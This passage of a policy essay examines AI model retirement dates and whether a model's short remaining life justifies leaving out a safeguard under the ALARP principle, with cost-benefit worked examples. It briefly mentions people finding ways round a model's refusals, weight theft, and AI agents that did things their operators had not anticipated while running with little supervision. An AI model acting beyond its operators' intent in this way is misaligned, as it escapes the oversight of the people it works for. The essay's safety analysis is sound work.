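When Google retires a model, customers may not notice the last of the three events. Requests to a retired Claude model fail, so the customer finds out. Google now sends requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash, so a customer's software may keep running on a different model. Google warned that some software would need changes, but a customer who missed the warning could be relying on safety tests of a model its software no longer uses.

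### The removal and return of GPT-4o

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT but kept it available through the API. Many users objected, some because they were attached to the older model's manner, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. LPCentre, a training company, says the confusion this caused led OpenAI to start giving ample notice.

OpenAI also added safeguards after the reversal. In September 2025 it began sending some sensitive conversations, such as those in which a user showed signs of acute distress, to a model that reasons longer before answering, whichever model the user had chosen. It introduced parental controls the same month. OpenAI thus gave GPT-4o users new protection without retraining the model, which it had already tried to withdraw.

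OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for the second time on 13 February 2026, about six months after restoring it. It also ended an API version tuned for ChatGPT that month. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reported that developers would have about three months to switch. Other versions of GPT-4o remained available through the API. OpenAI plans to end those in January 2027, 17 months after it first removed the model from ChatGPT.

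### How firm are the end dates?

Google has postponed the retirement of at least two models. Its *Model versions and lifecycle* originally gave 5 February 2026 as the retirement date for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Portkey, whose customers use Gemini models, later told them the date was 31 March. Google shut the model down on 1 June, almost four months after the original date.

Gemini 2.5 Pro outlasted its first shutdown date by even longer. Developers on Google's forum were preparing for 17 June 2026, exactly a year after the model's release. Google later changed its table to "Not before October 16, 2026", and on 18 September it promised to keep the Gemini 2.5 models running "until further notice". Just over six weeks later, Google gave notice for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the model's service ended on 1 December. It ran for five and a half months past the June date, which lengthened its life by almost half.

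In December 2025, the Chinese version of Google's deprecation page, *Gemini 弃用*, gave February and June 2026 as the earliest dates on which Google might shut down the two models, so Google did not necessarily break a promise. Someone who read them as shutdown dates would still have underestimated how long the models would stay in use.

Anthropic's dates are easy to misread in the same way. It lists each active model as retiring "not sooner than" a date that is usually a year after release. Going by an earlier copy of the list, Opus 4.1 retired on its earliest date, Opus 4 a month after its own, and Sonnet 4.5 two months after. The date for Claude Haiku 4.5 passed on 15 October 2026, and Anthropic has not yet said when it will retire that model. With these dates, Anthropic assures customers that a model will last at least that long. A retrofit judgment based on a short remaining life needs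 a date by which the model will be gone, like the limits that closed Britain's opted-out coal stations.

A model's retirement may not be permanent. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models, which are the numbers, produced by training, that make up a model. It hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. OpenAI tells customers that in some cases they may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by buying dedicated capacity.

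Other organisations can also affect how long a model is available. Amazon sets its own retirement dates for Claude models on Bedrock, as does Google on the part of Google Cloud that it manages, so a model can remain available there after Anthropic retires it from its own API. Microsoft listed 14 July 2025 as its platform's retirement date for a preview version of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, less than five months after the date in the version's name.

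Governments can also take models out of service. In June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days, as Parekh (2026) recounts in *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'*. No developer could have planned around that withdrawal, and it did not set a date for removing the models permanently.

### What happens when the successor is late?

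On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. Amodei said the delay was mainly meant to improve security for the model's weights and to improve alignment, which means making the model behave as people intend (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). He said no incident had prompted it. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

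A delay in releasing a successor can keep the current model in service longer, because customers need something to move to. Google announces a stable model's retirement date only after releasing the next stable version. Before Gemini 2.5 Pro's original June retirement date, a developer pointed out in *Clarification on Stable Replacement Models*, a thread on Google's forum, that the proposed successors were still previews. Google then moved the date. It gave no reason, but the lack of a stable successor is a likely explanation.

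If a developer always retired a model a fixed time after releasing its successor, delaying the successor by six weeks would keep the old model in service six weeks longer. That is about 10% longer for a model that would otherwise have served 14 months.

Anthropic's delay may have a smaller effect than this, or none. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that smaller-scale research is continuing and will make up some of the lost time. Anthropic has not named the next model or given a launch date, so there is no schedule to measure the delay against. It had already promised to keep Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, in service until at least November 2027. It also tends to recommend replacements several versions newer than the retiring model. For example, it recommends that customers of Opus 4.5, which retires in January 2027,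 move to Opus 5.5, which is already available.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the training delay will postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days, but considers this figure slightly too low. The forecast is about capabilities rather than release dates, but it gives reason to doubt that starting to train a model six weeks late delays everything that follows by six weeks.

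In the same announcement, Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had improved the classifiers that detect misuse. This pause may matter more for the models now in service, because it can hold back a successor that is already trained.

### Why published weights have no retirement date

The models discussed so far run on computers that the developer or its partners control. Some developers also publish a model's weights, and anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own machines without asking the developer or connecting to the internet.

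Google released two of its Gemma 4 models through the Gemini API in April 2026 and published their weights. It can stop offering them through the API at any time, remove the files from its download pages, stop issuing updates and release a better version. People who already have copies can still use them and pass them to others. A developer might withdraw the licence, but it would have to find each user and enforce the withdrawal, and some users would ignore it.

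Use of a model whose weights are published will probably fall as better models appear. But its use has no end date, so the developer has no figure for remaining life to put into a retrofit calculation. A safeguard added later would reach only people who chose to download the new version. The same is true of stolen weights, which is one reason the security work behind Anthropic's delay matters.

### The European deadline for older models

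The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives developers more time to comply for models already on the market than for new ones. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, began to apply on 2 August 2025. Developers must document their models, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks. For models placed on the EU market before 2 August 2025, the Act as enacted gives developers until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to postpone other parts of the Act would have left this deadline unchanged.

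Seven of the 12 models in the table came out before the cut-off: Claude Haiku 3, Claude Opus 4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On current plans, all seven will have left their developers' APIs by 14 January 2027, more than six months before the deadline. Their developers may therefore never have to make them comply with the Act, unless the models remain on sale elsewhere.

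This follows from the length of the transition. A model released just before the cut-off would have to stay in service for two years to reach the deadline, and of the models in the table, only Claude Haiku 3 and GPT-4o last that long. Both came out about a year or more before the cut-off, so they too will be retired before the deadline. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025 and OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, a few days too late to get the extra time.

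Some older models may still be in use at the deadline. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite came out eleven days before the cut-off and has no announced end date. Models whose weights were published before August 2025 will also still be in circulation. A developer that keeps distributing one in the EU will have to comply by the deadline, although the Act exempts some openly licensed models from part of the paperwork.

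## Does a short model life excuse leaving out a safeguard?

Developers typically retire an AI model after about 16 months, so nearly every model has a short remaining life compared with a reactor or an oil platform. A short remaining life can be a good reason to leave out a safeguard that works only on one model, but it is a poor reason to leave out one that would also work on later models, because the risk usually continues after the developer replaces the model.

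### What legal force does ALARP have for AI models?

British law applies the ALARP duty to some uses of AI, but has no rule written for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. According to HSE, the 1974 Act covers AI in workplaces because its objectives apply whatever technology an employer uses. If AI affects health and safety at work, the employer must assess the risk, including threats to cyber security, and reduce it so far as is reasonably practicable. An employer that let a model direct forklift trucks in a warehouse would have to do this.

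The developer may have a separate duty under section 6 of the Act, which covers anyone who designs, makes, imports or supplies an article for use at work. The government said in a written answer, copied by the website Parallel Parliament, that section 6 applies to AI and machine-learning software. The supplier has to devise tests sufficient to show that its product is safe. It is less clear whether a court would treat a model as an article for use at work if it runs on the developer's computers abroad and customers only send it requests.

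Neither duty clearly covers a model that helps a fraudster or gives dangerous advice to someone at home. Section 3 might, because a developer with staff in Britain is an employer whose work could harm the public. But HSE describes its role in terms of workplaces and workplace products.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee in November, reports that the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety and has not defined acceptable harms or risk thresholds. It suggests that a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm may be necessary. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published by the Joint Committee on Human Rights two months earlier, criticises the law for not targeting the companies that create AI systems and for letting them pass liability too easily to the businesses that use the systems.

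For most risks from a frontier model, then, the ALARP calculation applies only by analogy, as do the conditions on remaining life, which ONR wrote for nuclear sites. The analogy can show what the reasoning would require of a developer that adopted it voluntarily, or of all developers if Parliament made it law.

### Who has applied ALARP to AI?

Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025) applied the principle to machine learning in engineering in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*. Three of the five authors work with HSE. Their example is a small neural network used to find faults in X-ray images of welds, not a frontier model. They tested the network on 246 images and compared the expected cost of using a human inspector, the network alone, or the network with an inspector checking the most serious faults it reported.

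They then calculated that further testing of the network on 100 images of welds in which the metal had not filled the joint would be worth at most £5,107. If testing costs more than its benefit, they treat the network's risk as ALARP. This is an ordinary cost-benefit test, which is less demanding than *Edwards*. A disproportion factor of 3 would raise the spending limit to about £15,300.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) brought gross disproportion into safety cases for frontier AI. They write that a developer might deploy a model despite some remaining risk if reducing that risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. They do not propose a disproportion factor or calculate an example.

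Feakins and colleagues' main complaint is that AI researchers have adopted the safety case but not the way other industries use it. One influential proposal applies the safety case to a particular "deployment window" and relies heavily on tests of the finished model. Feakins and colleagues want the safety case to cover the system from the start of development until the developer takes it out of use. Neither their paper nor Di Francesco's works through the example of a model close to retirement.

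Feakins and colleagues also point out that even a negligible chance of an existential catastrophe would seem to make the severity of the harm infinite. They offer ALARP as a solution, but its test of gross disproportion is not enough by itself, because no finite cost is disproportionate to an infinite harm. Six months' exposure to such a harm is also as bad as ten years'. A developer can therefore use remaining life in the calculation only for harms that it can give a finite value.

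According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), many developers decide which risks to accept by using capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger particular safeguards. Under such a policy, a short life should not excuse leaving out a safeguard, because a model that crosses the threshold needs it whether the model will be in use for two months or two years.

Many developers also consider marginal risk, the difference between a model's risk and some baseline. If the baseline is the other models on the market, an old model will look safer as stronger ones appear, even though its own risk has not fallen. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that shifting baselines can hide an increase in absolute risk across the industry.

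### The developer's argument

A developer that wanted to use the ALARP calculation to refuse a safeguard could argue as follows:

1. A safeguard's benefit grows with the time the model stays in service.
2. This model has only a few months left.
3. The whole cost of the safeguard falls on this model.
4. The cost is therefore grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

Suppose a safeguard costs £2 million and prevents £1 million of expected harm a year, and the disproportion factor is 3. For a model with six months left, the limit on spending is £1.5 million (£1 million × 0.5 × 3), so the developer refuses to add it.

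**Benefit and time in service.** The harm a model causes may appear after the developer has retired it. If the model writes insecure code, for example, customers may keep that code in their software for years. The developer should count all the later damage as part of the harm from the months in which the model wrote the code. If the £1 million covers only damage that appears during service, and an equal amount appears afterwards, the limit doubles to £3 million and the developer has to add the safeguard.

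Weight theft is different because the thief can keep using the model after the service ends. A security measure that prevents a theft in the last six months of service also prevents years of misuse, so the service's remaining life is too short a period over which to measure its benefit.

A model's months in service are also only a proxy for how much it is used. Di Francesco and colleagues' calculation depends on how many images the network reads, so 1,000 images would justify ten times as much testing as 100, whether the network read them in a week or a year. Frontier models can gain users very quickly. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) puts the growth in revenue from these models at over 400% in a year.

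Revenue is a rough guide to usage because prices change. But if usage of the model in the example had also quintupled since the developer estimated the annual harm, and harm had risen in proportion, six months would now carry as much risk as two and a half years did before. The limit would then be £7.5 million.

The correction can also favour the developer. Customers often move to a newer model before the old one closes. If use falls steadily to zero over the six months, the model handles half the use that the simple calculation assumes, and the limit drops to £750,000. The developer has records of its own traffic, so it could forecast use directly.

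The safeguard breaks even after eight months, so refusing it is no longer justified if the developer postpones retirement by a little over two months. Google kept Gemini 2.5 Pro in service for five and a half months past the retirement date its customers had first prepared for. The same delay here would raise the limit to about £2.9 million.

How much of a safeguard's cost should be counted against one model depends on whether later models can reuse the safeguard. A filter that checks requests and answers, or a monitor that looks for suspicious accounts, is separate from the model's weights, so the developer can adapt it for the next model. If the developer instead retrains the model to refuse dangerous requests, it can't reuse the new weights in a successor, but it may be able to reuse the training examples.

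ONR's guide offers some support for sharing the cost. ONR allows a combined ALARP case for a measure shared by neighbouring nuclear sites, but only if the sites belong to the same legal entity. By analogy, a developer could spread the cost of a filter over its own models, but not over another company's. The rule covers sites operating side by side, so applying it to successive models requires a further inference.

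Even if the whole cost is charged to a model with six months left, the result depends on the gross disproportion factor. At a factor of 10, the limit is £5 million and the developer has to add the safeguard. Nobody has set a factor for AI. On the Sizewell B figures, a developer using a factor of 3 would have to show that the risk to the public is fairly low.

A regulator might also decide that the safeguard is good practice, in which case the developer could not reject it on cost-benefit grounds alone. Feakins and colleagues note that frontier AI lacks the established standards from which other industries derive their safety requirements. That does not make the developer's task easier under ONR's approach, because where a risk is novel, ONR treats good practice as only a starting point and expects a more detailed justification.

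### Is the decision about one model or a continuing service?

Suppose the developer replaces its model every six months and can refit the safeguard to each new model for £0.3 million. To cover the four models it runs over two years, the developer would pay for the original safeguard once and for three refits.

| What the developer counts | Period | Cost | Limit at a factor of 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
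| This model only | 6 months | £2 million | £1.5 million | May refuse |
| This model and the next | 1 year | £2.3 million | £3 million | Must add it |
| Four models | 2 years | £2.9 million | £6 million | Must add it |
| Four models, rebuilding the safeguard each time | 2 years | £8 million | £6 million | May refuse |

The risk in any month is the same in every row. A developer that considers each model separately can refuse the safeguard four times and leave £2 million of expected harm unprevented. The chemical plant's owner did something similar by extending the plant's life three years at a time, but an inspector would find the developer's pattern harder to notice because every model retires on time, while the plant's owner had to postpone a closing date.

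One reason to treat each model separately is that a new model is a different product and may behave differently. The safety chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which is for developers of general-purpose AI, covers models rather than the systems built from them, although signatories agree to consider the surrounding software. In the nuclear industry, an operator building several reactors to the same design has to show that the risk from each one is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). But the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) will generally let the operator use the previous reactor as a template without reopening arguments it has already justified.

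The developer should count the whole service if the hazard and the safeguard both carry over, that is, if people will ask the next model for the same dangerous help and the same filter can stop it. This fits ONR's expectation that an operator assesses a long project as a whole, not just part of it. If the successor needs a completely new safeguard, the developer has a stronger case for counting one model at a time. In the example, the four-model calculation supports leaving out the safeguard once each refit costs more than about £1.33 million.

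Even if the developer is not sure of four models and considers only the next one, it has to add the safeguard as long as there is at least a 42% chance that the successor will appear and use it.

Developers weaken their argument from cost if they reply that the present model can do without the safeguard because the next one will have it. If a developer will spend £2 million on the safeguard in six months anyway, building it now adds only £0.3 million for the refit and about £35,000 in interest at 3.5% a year. The limit for six months of protection is still £1.5 million, so the developer has to build the safeguard now unless it cannot be ready in time.

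### When is the developer right to refuse?

The developer has a good case if the safeguard requires retraining, a protected successor is weeks away, and an interim measure covers the gap.

Suppose a model poses the same risk of £1 million a year, but the developer will replace it with a protected successor in eight weeks. Retraining and testing the old model would take six weeks and cost £300,000. The safeguard would then protect people for two weeks and prevent about £38,000 of harm, which justifies spending only £115,000.

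The developer can also switch on a simple filter within a day. The filter costs £50,000 and removes 60% of the risk. Over eight weeks it prevents about £92,000 of harm, which puts the spending limit at £277,000, so the developer must use the filter. With the filter running, retraining would prevent only another £15,000 of harm. Retraining the old model could even delay the protected successor if the same engineers had to stop work on it.

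This argument depends on the old model leaving service when its successor arrives, but developers often keep both available. For example, Anthropic's customers could use Claude Sonnet 4.5 through the API for about nine months after its successor came out.

The successor may also be late, since training runs can be delayed, as Anthropic's next one was. In the example, retraining would become justified if the successor were 11 weeks late, or just over three weeks late without the filter. The developer could therefore set a date in advance to start retraining or withdraw the old model. It could also send risky requests to a model that already has the safeguard, much as OpenAI did for users of GPT-4o.

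### How does a model differ from a plant?

ONR's *NS-TAST-GD-017 Annex 6* defines ageing as a gradual change in the characteristics of a structure, system or component with time or use. A model's weights stay the same however many requests it answers, so its developer does not face the rising failure rates that strengthen the case for upgrading a worn plant.

The risk can still increase as people find new ways to get round a model's refusals and customers connect the model to tools that did not exist when the developer tested it. Di Francesco and colleagues warn that changes in a model's operating conditions can invalidate the original risk assessment. This is more like obsolescence than ageing, both of which ONR covers in the same guide.

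Safeguards can be much quicker to install on AI models than on aircraft. Engineers would have needed years to fit a warning system to the Nimrod fleet, one aircraft at a time, but a developer can add a finished filter almost simultaneously to every copy of a model it runs, so little of the model's remaining life is lost to installation. Developing the filter can still take months, and a poorly tested one may block harmless requests.

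The many copies of a model also share its weaknesses. A newly discovered trick that defeats one copy will probably work on all of them, whereas a hundred plants with the same annual chance of an explosion will rarely explode in the same week. The Joint Committee on Human Rights warned that harm from AI can happen very quickly and on a huge scale. A model with two months left could therefore still cause a very large accident, which the average annual figure may not reflect well.

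The greatest difference between a new model and an old one is how much more the new one can do. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, a ministerial statement to Parliament, cited tests by the government's AI Security Institute of how long a cyber task the leading models can be relied on to finish. Since late 2024 that length had been doubling every five months, and the newest models were ahead of the trend. At that rate, a model six months newer can handle cyber tasks about 2.3 times as long.

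A more capable successor may do more damage without the safeguard. If the harm that the safeguard prevents grows by half with each new model, the limit for the four-model service rises from £6 million to about £12.2 million. But an old filter may not work on a more capable model, in which case the developer has to pay for a new one with each model. Water sprays on an oil platform do not have this problem, because the equipment they protect stays much the same.

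Past accidents are also a weak guide to future harm. Narayan described several cases from the summer of 2026 in which AI agents, working for hours or days with little supervision, did things their operators had not anticipated. A harm estimate based on the previous year's models would have missed some of these.

### Which of ONR's conditions could a model meet?

ONR has five conditions for relying on a short remaining life. The table applies them to models by analogy, using a model's expected time in service in place of design life.

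| ONR's condition | Model that the developer runs | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining life is short compared with design life | Yes, but only in the last few months | No, because use has no end date |
| The operator keeps monitoring and reviewing | Yes | No, because the developer cannot see most of the use |
| The ALARP case uses current data and standards | Yes, where standards exist | Only in part |
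| Risk stays below the unacceptable level | Unknown until someone sets the level | Unknown until someone sets the level |
| The end of life is irrevocably fixed | Not with the usual retirement dates | No |

ONR's figure of ten years can't help decide whether a model's remaining life is short, because every model in service would count as short. A proportion works better. Ten years is a sixth of a reactor's 60-year design life, and a sixth of a model's 16-month life is less than three months, so by this measure the model with six months left does not have a short remaining life.

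Monitoring is easier for a developer than for most plant operators, since every request passes through the developer's computers. Developers that sign the European code already recognise the importance of continuously assessing whether their safeguards work. Keeping the ALARP case up to date would be a bigger change for developers that justify a model's safety mainly at release.

The condition on unacceptable risk is harder to apply. Parliament has not set an unacceptable level of risk for AI, and some developers have not set a precise one for themselves. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), reviewers found that companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds and genuinely independent audits. If a model exceeded an agreed level, its developer would have less excuse for carrying on than the operator of a radioactive waste store, because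 the developer can simply stop running the model.

A developer could meet the condition on the closing date by making a binding commitment not to run the model after that date unless the safeguard is working. Britain has no obvious body to enforce such a commitment. The AI Security Institute is not a regulator, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the lack of powers to halt deployment among the gaps in the law. The developer could instead put the commitment in its contracts, but the customers who could agree to waive it are also those most likely to want the old model kept running.
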